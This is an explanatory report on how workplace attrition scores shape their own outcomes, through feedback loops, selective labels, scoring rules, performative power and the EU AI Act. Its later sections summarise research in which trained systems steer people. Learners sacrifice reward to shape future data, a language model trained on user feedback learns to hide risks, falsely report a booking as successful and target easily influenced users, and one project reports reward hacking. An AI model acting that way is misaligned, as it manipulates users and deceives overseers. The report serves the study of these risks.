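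No score can come true in this workplace. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that at least one forecast must come true if outcomes respond smoothly to forecasts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the argument with a graph. In this case, the horizontal axis would show the score and the vertical axis the resulting quit rate, both from 0 to 100 percent. A score comes true wherever the curve meets the diagonal, and any unbroken line from the left edge of the square to the right edge must touch the diagonal. Here the cut-off breaks the line. The quit rate is 40 percent at a score of 25 percent and 15 percent at any higher score, so the curve jumps from above the diagonal to below it without touching it.

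A more gradual response would remove the cycle. Suppose managers gave more help the higher the score, so that the quit rate fell evenly from 40 percent at a score of zero to 15 percent at a score of 50. A score that started at 40 percent would change to 20, 30, 25 and then 27.5 percent with each retraining, and eventually settle at about 26.7 percent. This score would correctly predict the quit rate with partial help, but a manager who wants to know who needs help would find it hard to interpret, because it would differ from the risk without help and the risk with full help.

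A better solution is to record who received help and forecast what would happen without it. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest something similar for banks, which could make their forecasts of default depend on the interest rate they charge. The employer in this example would keep the score at 40 percent and help the group every year. Only 15 percent would quit, so the forecast would look badly wrong, but an accurate estimate of *p*₀ should be higher than the actual quit rate when the help works. After a few years, though, the employer would have no recent data on people who went without help, unless it withheld help from a few people.

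### Calibrated at a poor equilibrium

Averaging over more years steadies the score but not the quit rate. If the employer in the third example uses the average quit rate for all the years since it launched the score, the score gradually approaches 25 percent, while the actual rate keeps jumping between 15 and 40 percent. The average is 25 percent because managers help in about three years out of five in the long run. The score therefore comes close to the long-run average but misses each year's actual rate by about 10 or 15 points.

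Perdomo proves that this trick works very generally. A learning algorithm makes a series of predictions, updates its model after each outcome and keeps every version. The employer then scores each new person with a version picked at random. The resulting predictor is well calibrated on the data it influences, even if outcomes change abruptly at a cut-off score, and it can also be calibrated within many subgroups. Perdomo also proves that if the subgroups and other tests are rich enough, the predictor is performatively stable, meaning that no model on a chosen list would fit the resulting data better.

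A predictor can be right on average without being good. In Perdomo's counterexample, the forecaster uses no information about individuals and gives everyone the same probability, *p*. The event's true probability is one percentage point higher than *p* if *p* is 50 percent or less, and one point lower if *p* is above 50 percent. Every forecast is therefore wrong by one point. But a forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between forecasting 50 percent and very slightly more is right on average, because the true probabilities are then 51 percent and just over 49 percent, and the errors cancel out.

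In a workplace that behaved like this, the forecasts would come arbitrarily close to perfect calibration but explain none of the variation in who left. Their average squared error would be about 0.25, the highest that any forecast could produce there. A forecast of zero would lead to a quit rate of 1 percent and an average squared error of 0.01. A forecast of 100 percent would have the same error, since 99 percent would quit.

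Perdomo built the example to show what can happen even when a score is calibrated, and there is no reason to think any real workforce responds in exactly this way.

### Outcomes that an employer never sees

Employers at least find out whether each member of staff left. In hiring, they never find out how the applicants they rejected would have done, so some errors produce no data that could correct them. Suppose a model wrongly gives career changers a very low score. The employer interviews none of them, so next year's data contain no career changers who did well. Retraining on that data cannot fix the mistake. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

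*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) is the best study of the problem in personnel decisions. It uses 88,666 applications for jobs in areas such as consulting, financial analysis and data science at a large American company between January 2016 and April 2019. Recruiters rejected 95 percent of applicants after reading their applications, and about a tenth of those they interviewed joined the company. Li and colleagues asked whether an algorithm could have chosen better people to interview.

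They compared the recruiters with two algorithms. One was an ordinary prediction model, which picked the applicants most likely to be hired according to past data. The other, called an upper confidence bound method, added a bonus for uncertainty. If two applicants both have an estimated 10 percent chance of being hired, but the plausible range is 9 to 11 percent for one and 4 to 16 percent for the other, this algorithm prefers the applicant with the wider range, because the chance might be as high as 16 percent. Interviewing that applicant also shows whether the high estimate was justified, and the algorithm can use the result when it scores later applicants. Both algorithms received new outcomes over time, but only the second chose applicants partly for what it could learn from them.

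| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of those chosen | Estimated share who would be hired |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Ordinary prediction model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |

Both algorithms also chose more women than the recruiters did. When Li and colleagues hid race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring algorithm, it still chose more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did. Exploration lowered hiring success by about five points compared with the ordinary model during the period studied.

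The last column of the table is an estimate, because the algorithms often chose people whom the company never interviewed. Li and colleagues filled the gap with the results of similar applicants who were interviewed. If recruiters interviewed one in twenty people with a certain kind of record, each interviewee stands in for twenty applicants. The estimate would be wrong if recruiters chose people based on something missing from the data. It is fairly safe to assume they didn't, since they never met the applicants and worked from much the same information, although they could see the name of an applicant's university, while the data recorded only its rank.

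Two other checks support the result. Among people who were interviewed, those with high scores from either algorithm were much more likely to be hired, while the recruiters' preferences were almost unrelated to who was hired. The company also assigned applications to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were stricter than others. If recruiters had been good at spotting hidden talent, the people who got past a strict one should have done better than those who got past a lenient one, but they didn't.

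These are strong results for a study of old records, but nobody used either algorithm to make a decision. The algorithms could learn only from applicants whom recruiters had interviewed, so the exploring one could not learn the results of all its choices. Success meant that the company made an offer and the applicant accepted it, which is weak evidence of how well the person later did the job. If interviewers underestimated some groups, both algorithms would have learned to do the same. Li and colleagues had performance ratings and promotion records for a small number of the people hired, and these weakly supported the main results.

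The study shows how an employer can correct a mistake that its own choices hide. An employer using a flight-risk score could do the equivalent of interviewing an applicant it is unsure about by training some employees whom managers would otherwise assume will leave. Interviewing an applicant reveals an outcome that the employer would not otherwise have seen, but training an employee may also change the outcome.

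### Kinds of feedback loop

The missing outcomes of rejected applicants and the resignations of unsupported staff come from different kinds of feedback loop. *A Classification of Feedback Loops* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts such loops by what the decision changes.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example from personnel |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who is there to be scored | Part-time staff leave after years of poor scores, and few others apply |
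| Individual | What the person is really like | An employee who gets no training falls behind in her skills |
| Feature | What the record contains | A manager passes someone over, so her time since last promotion grows |
| Model | Which cases enter the training data | The employer learns how its recruits did, but not the people it rejected |
| Outcome | Whether the predicted event happens | A flagged employee loses her manager's support and resigns |

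Several of these can operate at once, as when Maria loses her training place. An outcome becomes part of a loop only if the employer uses it again, for example to retrain the model. If Maria resigns because of her score and nobody retrains the model, the prediction was self-fulfilling, but there is no loop.

The sampling loop can be especially hard to notice. Pagan and colleagues describe speech-recognition products that work badly for people with foreign accents. Those people stop using the product, the company collects less of their speech, and the product gets worse for them. Its measured accuracy may not fall, however, since they no longer use it. Likewise, an employer whose score treated part-time staff unfairly could end up with too few of them to detect the problem.

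Pagan and colleagues call a loop adversarial when people drive it on purpose. An employee who feigns interest in other jobs to get a pay rise would be an example. Not all loops are harmful, and some reduce a bias instead of reinforcing it.

Researchers have paid little attention to the outcome loop, the feedback loop that matters most for flight-risk scores. Pagan and colleagues reviewed 24 papers on feedback in automated decisions and listed only one under that heading. Delay makes these loops hard to study. Fybish and Susnjak point out that the effects may become visible only after a model has been in use for some time.

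Employers create another problem if they let a model produce the labels used to train its successor. This could happen with ratings of performance or potential that software drafts and managers accept, but not with resignations, because a person either leaves or doesn't. Taori and Hashimoto studied the general problem in *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), mostly with image and language models. To adapt one of their examples, suppose that two-thirds of a group of employees with indistinguishable records are rated "solid" and a third are rated "high potential". A model that always gives the most likely rating will rate every similar newcomer "solid". If the newcomers double the size of the data, the share rated "solid" rises from 67 to 83 percent, although nobody's work has changed.

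Fresh human judgement limits the damage. If each round adds *m* labels from people and *k* from the model, and each new model adds at most δ to the bias in its training data, then the total bias can never exceed

δ × (*m* + *k*) / *m*

With 80 ratings from the model for every 20 from managers, the bias can grow to at most five times that of a single round. With no independent ratings from managers, there is no limit, and ratings in which managers merely approve the software's suggestions would not count as independent. The limit applies to bias measured relative to the original human labels, so it does not cover any bias the managers already had.

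### What European law requires

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act has a rule about feedback loops, but it doesn't yet apply to employment systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the rule covers high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they go on sale or into use. Developers must remove or minimise the risk that biased outputs will affect the system's later inputs, and make sure that appropriate measures deal with any such loops.

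The Act set 2 August 2026 as the general starting date for its rules on high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, amended the Act before then. Stand-alone systems in fields such as employment now have until 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. Some systems already in use also have a grace period, so the rule may reach certain older tools later or not at all.

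The Act's employment category includes tools for recruiting staff, deciding on promotion and dismissal, and monitoring or evaluating employees. It would probably cover most flight-risk scores that managers use to make decisions about individuals. It is less clear what the rule on feedback loops would require of them. A vendor that refits its model once a year and releases it as a new version might argue that the system does not "continue to learn". An employer whose managers withdraw support from high scorers could point out that a score of 30 percent is not biased in the ordinary statistical sense, because 30 percent of the people who receive it do quit. The rule also applies only to systems that keep learning, so it would not cover a score that is never retrained, even though such a score can still cause people to leave.

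## Could a learned predictor steer people toward its forecasts?

A learned predictor could steer people if its developers choose between models using outcomes that the models influenced. Steering means raising measured accuracy by moving outcomes toward the forecasts rather than by improving the forecasts. Selection alone can produce it, even if the program doesn't plan or understand people. Researchers have produced steering in simulations, but the case for expecting it from flight-risk scores still rests on argument alone.

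### Three claims that need different evidence

The worry about steering combines three claims, and strong evidence for one of them can be no evidence at all for another.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What this would look like for a flight-risk score |
|---|---|---|
| A model changes its own data | A trial that shows or hides its predictions at random | More flagged staff resign when managers can see the flags |
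| Its objective rewards the change | A comparison of its measured performance with and without the influence | The score looks more accurate when managers can see the flags |
| Training produces a model that exploits the reward | Repeated training runs, some in which influencing people can improve the result and some in which it can't | Models chosen for their accuracy in use drive out more people than models chosen while their scores were hidden |

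Krueger and colleagues, who coined the term auto-induced distribution shift, also introduced terms for incentives that a learner may or may not act on. An incentive is *present* if some behaviour would improve measured performance. It is *revealed* if the learner would adopt that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the learner does adopt it. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*. For example, any model would score better if it memorised the answers to its final test, but developers hide this incentive by keeping the test data out of training.

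The online investment game supports the first two claims, because borrowers moved toward the model's predictions, which raised its AUC. But the researchers had fixed the model beforehand, so it could not learn from the gain.

### Two tests for hidden incentives

To test the third claim, Krueger and colleagues built two simulations so simple that a learner would almost certainly exploit any incentive its training revealed. In both, a learner can make its task easier later by doing worse now. It passes the test if it does not do this.

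In one test, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes trivial to predict. The false prediction adds at least 0.25 to the average squared error in the current round and removes the other number's whole variance from the error in the next, so it reduces total error whenever that variance is well above 0.25.

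The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move:

| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last round | 0 | ½ |
| Defected last round | −1 | −½ |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but it lowers the next round's reward by one point. Krueger and colleagues set up the learner to maximize only the current round's reward, so it should always defect. In this test, cooperation is a sign of trouble because it means the learner is giving up current reward to improve its future situation.

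Learners trained in the ordinary way passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and makes random changes to settings such as learning speed. Learners now often failed, although the measure of performance had not changed. Failures were more common when the population was larger (up to 1,000 learners) and when the outer loop made these replacements more often.

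Ordinary training in the prisoner's dilemma adjusts a learner according to the reward that immediately follows each move, and that reward always favours defecting. The outer loop instead compares whole learners. A learner that usually cooperates gets 0 each round, while one that usually defects gets −½, so the outer loop tends to copy the cooperators. This happens even if it compares rewards from only one round, because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too.

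A different outer loop, which adjusted learners according to their total reward over an interval, also produced cooperation, but only when the interval was longer than one round. So an outer loop can reveal the incentive in at least two ways. It can optimize reward over a longer period than the training inside it does, or it can respond to the correlation between a learner's habits and the situation those habits have created.

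An outer loop isn't always necessary. Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of what each action earns, failed the prisoner's dilemma test in 10 of 30 runs. Because the learner mostly repeated its last move, it usually cooperated right after a round in which it had already cooperated, and this made cooperating look better than it was. These failures depended on a starting point that the researchers had set by hand, and without it the learner always came to defect. With it, the failures could persist even in runs of 50,000 rounds.

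### The news recommender

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step, a reader arrives, and the recommender predicts which article the reader will click and puts that article at the top. Readers of that type then become more interested in that kind of article, and more or less likely to return depending on how much the article appealed to them. The recommender can therefore become more accurate by learning what readers like, by changing what they like, or by driving away readers who are hard to predict.

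The researchers ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, with and without an outer loop that replaced the least accurate recommenders with copies of the most accurate every ten steps. With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, readers' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of readers changed faster. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of reader was left.

A more accurate recommender might change its readers more just because it is better, so the researchers also compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. Those that had gone through selection changed their readers more than the others did when accuracy was above 60 percent, and less when it was below. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong performers respond to the incentive. The comparison helps, but it doesn't fully separate accuracy from influence, because accuracy in this simulation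 depends partly on how the readers have changed.

The researchers emphasise that they built the influence on readers into the simulation, so the experiment does not measure how strongly real recommendations change people. It shows that selecting for accuracy can increase a change that was already happening. This result held only when the readers started out evenly mixed and the audience changed faster than individual interests. The outer loop also selected every ten steps, far more often than any employer could compare attrition models. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, has published code for replicating parts of the prisoner's dilemma test, but replicating a toy problem would not show how often selection reveals such incentives in practice.

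### Swapping environments

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through several copies of the environment. If a learner gives up current performance for later gains, those gains go to whichever learner arrives next, so the sacrifice no longer makes the outer loop more likely to copy the learner that made it.

Swapping brought the results of both tests close to normal, and every Q-learning run passed. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every round, where learners still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. In the news simulation, swapping had no noticeable effect on how much readers changed when the outer loop was running, and it slowed learning when the loop was off. The researchers think the method doesn't suit that simulation because the copies of the news site become increasingly different, so what works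 in one may fail in another.

Swapping would also do little for flight-risk scores. An employer could rotate its models through different departments each month, but if a model flags Maria in January and she resigns in June because of the flag, the forecast still counts as correct, whichever department the model is in by then. The learner in the simulations makes its later predictions easier, whereas a flight-risk score can influence the outcome it is itself judged against, so rotation doesn't separate that influence from the reward.

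### Could an employer select for a harmful score?

An attrition classifier fitted once to past records cannot improve its fit by influencing managers. The employees in those records had stayed or left before the model existed, so the fitting process cannot favour settings that would have changed their decisions.

Yearly retraining doesn't reward a predictor for influencing outcomes either. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that retraining takes the latest outcomes as given. A retrained score can end up at a poor equilibrium, but the process doesn't favor that equilibrium over a better one.

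Choosing between models by their accuracy in use is different, because this outer loop can favor a model that makes its own forecasts come true. Suppose an employer tries two models in two similar divisions of 1,000 staff, and each model flags half the staff. Model A is the better forecaster. If nobody acted on the flags, 22 percent of the people it flags and 8 percent of the rest would quit, compared with 20 and 10 percent for model B. Managers ignore model A's flags. But model B gives a reason with each flag, such as "low commitment", and managers give up on the people it flags. As a result, 30 percent of them quit. After a year, model A has an AUC of 0.64 and model B has 0.66. The employer keeps model B, although it is the worse forecaster and has caused 50 extra resignations.

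This is an argument and not an observed case. It needs several assumptions:

- The models differ in how they affect people, and not just in how well they forecast.
- The more successful model's flags make people more likely to leave. If managers respond with help instead, selection works against the most useful models and favours those whose flags managers ignore.
- The employer judges the models on what happened after managers saw the scores.
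- The measure of accuracy improves when flagged people leave, as the AUC does.
- The effect is large enough to stand out from chance and from differences in forecasting skill.

The assumption about managers is the most doubtful. At the spa chain and the supermarkets, attention to employees likely to leave seems to have reduced quitting or made little difference, although both companies had told managers to be supportive. The risk also depends on how much selection takes place. A vendor that tests many versions on hundreds of customers would have many more chances to favour a harmful one by accident than an employer that compares two models once a year.

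The employer can avoid the problem by storing both models' scores for a year without showing them to anyone. In the example, model A would then do better, by 0.64 to 0.60. But the employer would go a year without the tool, and the hidden test wouldn't show whether either model helps to keep employees, which is presumably what the employer wants to know.

A vendor could also steer on purpose. Shmueli and Tafti (2020), in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, describe a fictitious ride-sharing company that wants to sell risk scores for its drivers to an insurer. The company predicts how much each driver will use the app while driving, and sends more notifications to the drivers it has called risky. A learning program rewarded for narrowing the gap between forecast and behaviour could choose the notifications. The company's trial would look impressive, but the notifications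 would have made the risky drivers more dangerous. The accuracy might also disappear once the insurer used the scores for drivers nobody had manipulated.

A pilot can give misleading results even when everyone involved is honest. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study how well a model generalises when both the people in a sample and the wider population react to its predictions. In the worst case, the sample fulfils the predictions while the population does the opposite. A tool that predicts which employees will quit might look accurate in a pilot department where managers give up on the employees it flags, then look useless in the rest of the company, where managers offer them help. Rodemann and colleagues prove limits on how large such errors can be, but they don't show that the worst case is common.

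### When pay for accuracy rewards influence

Forecasters have a version of the same problem. A scoring rule is a formula that scores a forecast against what then happens. One common rule penalizes the squared error. Under this rule, if the forecast doesn't influence the outcome, a forecaster does best on average by reporting the probability she believes. A rule with this property is called strictly proper.

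Chan proved that strictly proper rules lose the property when forecasts influence outcomes. Chan's drift model is the earlier formula for a quit rate that moves partway toward the score, with *p* as the base rate and α as the weight on the score. For the squared penalty, if α is below one half, the forecast that pays best is

*p* + α(2*p* − 1) / (2 − 4α)

or the nearest possible value if this falls below 0 or above 1. It equals the honest forecast only when *p* is 50 percent.

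Suppose Maria has a 30 percent chance of resigning. The forecast with the lowest average penalty is 27.5 percent if α is 0.1, and zero if α is 0.4. In the second case, an honest forecast of 30 percent would bring an average penalty of 0.21. A forecast of zero would reduce Maria's chance of leaving to 18 percent and the average penalty to 0.18, so the forecaster would score better by giving a forecast they knew was wrong.

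Chan's theorem covers every strictly proper rule, not just the squared penalty, and every probability other than 0, 50 and 100 percent. It also covers a second model, in which very confident forecasts push the probability back toward 50 percent, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because polls make victory look certain. The forecaster does better by exaggerating how far the probability is from 50 percent in the drift model, and by understating that distance in the second.

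In the drift model, the squared penalty rewards pushing probabilities away from 50 percent. Most employees have less than a 50 percent chance of resigning in a year, so it mostly rewards preventing resignations. At the supermarket chain where 70 to 90 percent of cashiers quit each year, it would instead reward pushing the remaining cashiers out. In the earlier example of a model that flagged half of 1,000 staff, withdrawing training from the flagged staff raised the AUC. If the forecasts stayed at 20 and 10 percent, however, it would have worsened the average squared error from 0.125 to 0.155, while helping the flagged staff would have lowered it to 0.101. An employer that selected models by squared error would therefore favour helping flagged staff, while one that selected by AUC would favour withdrawing their training.

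Oesterheld and colleagues extend these results beyond Chan's two models. They call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once the forecast is public. Even when only one honest forecast exists, some other forecast may pay better, and under fairly mild conditions the best-paid forecast is almost never honest. With the squared penalty and a yes-or-no event, its error is at most

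*L* × |forecast − 50%|

where *L* is the largest change in the real probability for each point of change in the forecast. If *L* is 0.1, the best-paid forecast can be wrong by at most 5 percentage points. A score with little influence therefore gives a forecaster little reason to lie.

Their example of several honest forecasts is a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. They assume people respond to the forecast in a way that would make 10, 60 or 90 percent accurate if published. Under the squared penalty, 10 and 90 percent score equally well, and both score better than 60 percent. Rewarding accuracy would therefore give the AI no reason to choose the forecast that makes a run unlikely over the one that makes it likely.

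For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a specially designed scoring rule can bring the highest-earning forecast arbitrarily close to an honest one, provided the forecast's influence on the event has a known limit. However, the reward for accuracy must then vary enormously, so a forecaster might earn millions for accuracy near one probability and a few cents near another. With three or more possible outcomes, such as staying, resigning and being dismissed, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In their simulations with simple responses, errors above 5 to 10 percent were common.

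### Can better rules remove the reward?

Chan suggests paying the forecaster a fixed fee and imposing a penalty if an audit finds that the forecast was dishonest. This could work for a human consultant, but Chan admits it is unclear how to penalize an algorithm this way. The auditor would also need to know what the probability would have been without any influence. For a flight-risk score, this is *p*₀, which can't be observed.

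Another approach is to ask for a separate forecast for each action the manager might take. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves that this makes a correct forecast possible if the forecast affects the outcome only through the manager's action and nothing else affects both the action and the outcome. "Maria has a 40 percent chance of leaving if she gets no pay rise and a 15 percent chance if she gets one" can then be true whatever the manager decides. The first condition would fail if Maria saw the forecast and reacted to it herself.

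Ordinary scoring rules can reward false forecasts even when the forecasts are conditional. Suppose an employee has a 95 percent chance of leaving without a pay rise and a 50 percent chance with one. If the forecaster reports this honestly, the manager will probably offer the rise, and the average squared penalty will be 0.25. If the forecaster instead claims that the rise would make no difference, the manager saves the money and the employee almost certainly leaves. The average penalty falls to about 0.05, and nobody finds out that the claim was false because the rise is never offered.

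Boeken and colleagues offer two solutions. One is to tie the forecaster's reward to how well things turn out for the decision-maker, so that the forecaster has no reason to mislead them. The other is to score only the gap between the forecast and the probabilities it led to, with no bonus for outcomes that are easy to predict. Both can reward correct forecasts, but neither ensures that the employee is better off, because her employer may prefer an outcome that she doesn't.

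### Performative power

How much an organisation could gain by steering depends on how much its predictions can move people. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's performative power as

*P* = the largest value, over all the predictors *f* the firm could use, of the average of E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z*_*f*(*u*))]

Here *z*(*u*) is the current data about person *u*, *z*_*f*(*u*) is what the data would be if the employer used *f*, and "dist" is a chosen measure of the difference. If the measure counts only whether someone resigns, *P* is the largest share of employees whose outcome the employer could change by switching to another score. *P* includes changes in either direction, so the power to prevent resignations counts as much as the power to cause them.

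Hardt and colleagues also split a new model's loss into its loss on data from current conditions and the change in that loss when using the model changes the data. Learning reduces the first part, and steering reduces the second. A firm that trains on historical data works only on learning, but a firm that chooses models by A/B tests, which compare them on live users, optimises both together. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe performative prediction as a search for models that do well on the data they themselves bring about. A model found this way may do well because it forecasts well or because it steers people well.

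Performative power, *P*, limits the gain from steering. The loss of an ordinary model, trained on past data, exceeds that of the best possible steering model by at most 4*LP*, where *L* is the most the loss can change per unit of change in a person's data. For squared error and resignations, *L* is 1. If an employer could change the outcome for 2 in every 100 employees, steering could lower the average squared error by at most 0.08. That limit is loose, because at the English hospital trust, where about 11 percent left each year, giving everyone a score of 11 percent would produce an average squared error of only about 0.10. The limit rules out steering by a firm with no power, but it doesn't rule out large gains from steering by a firm with modest power.

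Because *P* is a maximum, the measured effect of any one predictor gives a lower limit on *P*. In the Swiss trial, seeing a short forecast made job seekers about 7 percentage points more likely to find work within three months. This implies that the employment office had a performative power of at least about 0.07 over that group and that outcome.

In the market models of Hardt and colleagues, a monopoly that can tailor its decisions to each person has the most power to steer people. Outside options reduce a firm's power because people won't put more effort into adapting to its algorithm than its service is worth to them. With two competing firms, this power can fall to zero. This may not carry over to flight-risk scores. A technician with a standing offer from a rival doesn't need to change her behaviour to suit her employer's model, but she is also much easier to push out.

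### Learned systems that exploited their influence

The experiment closest to learned steering rewarded a model for approval instead of accuracy. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn positive ratings from users simulated by other language models. After each round of conversations, they adjusted it toward replies rated thumbs up and away from those rated thumbs down.

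In one set of conversations, users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulation assumed that users who went ahead would enjoy it at first and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users became much more likely to go ahead. This is steering, because the model got its reward by changing what people did. In another set, a booking tool failed and users reacted badly when told. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip.

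Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the model had already had safety training and rarely misbehaved at the start. When only 2 percent of users in therapy-like conversations were easy to influence, the model learned to recognise them from clues about their character and encouraged their harmful plans, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often detected no change. An employer that checked only the average effect of a flight-risk score could miss its effect on a similarly small group.

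This is good evidence for the third claim in a setting where the reward is user feedback. It is weaker evidence about real people, since the researchers chose how the simulated users would react, and they call the harmful-advice set-up unrealistic. It is also little evidence of whether the model planned anything. Williams and colleagues let it write out its reasoning in private and found some passages that looked like strategic manipulation, but more often the reasoning justified whatever training had rewarded. Extra safety training and filtering out bad conversations helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

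Evidence from real platforms mostly concerns the first claim. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a content platform, where a temporary campaign to promote socially beneficial moderation changed what people clicked. The recommender learned from those clicks and rearranged people's feeds, so they kept using the platform more after the campaign ended. The recommender made the change last, but people designed the campaign, and the experiment doesn't show that training favoured recommenders that change their users.

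*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes an outer loop on live users. Its developers improved a set of chatbots over 15 versions, with millions of users, and engagement kept rising for nine months after launch. The bots also broke their instructions 78 percent less often, so they improved in at least one respect. But we can't tell from engagement alone how much of the rise came from better conversation and how much from changing what users wanted. The developers describe detecting reward hacking as an unsolved problem. Reward hacking is when a system scores well in ways its designers didn't intend.

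Users' habits may be easiest to influence early on. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) analysed on the order of a million chat logs and found that the way people address a language model forms within three to five sessions and then tends to persist. A system that affected those first sessions could have a lasting effect on its own data, but the logs don't show that any system learned to do so.

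### What the workplace evidence adds

The workplace studies make steering seem easier in one respect, since they show that a prediction can influence people without being accurate. Military instructors changed how they treated people in response to random labels, and Swiss caseworkers did so in response to a nearly worthless forecast. A learned predictor in the same position wouldn't need to discover how to persuade managers, because selection would only have to favour the flags they already react to.

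But these studies don't show what models learn to do. No training process chose the instructors' labels or rewarded the Swiss model for the extra job seekers who found work quickly. The results would have been the same if someone had made up the predictions. The studies are strong evidence for the first claim but none for the third, so the boot-camp experiment is not evidence that algorithms learn to manipulate employees.

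The studies help predict which models an employer would end up with if it selected them by AUC. Selection would favour models whose flags cause resignations where managers respond to a flag by giving up on the employee, but models whose flags are ignored where managers respond with attention, as in the supermarkets. An employer with enough staff could test this by choosing one series of models on their accuracy when managers can't see the scores and another on their accuracy in use, then comparing resignations under the two after several rounds.
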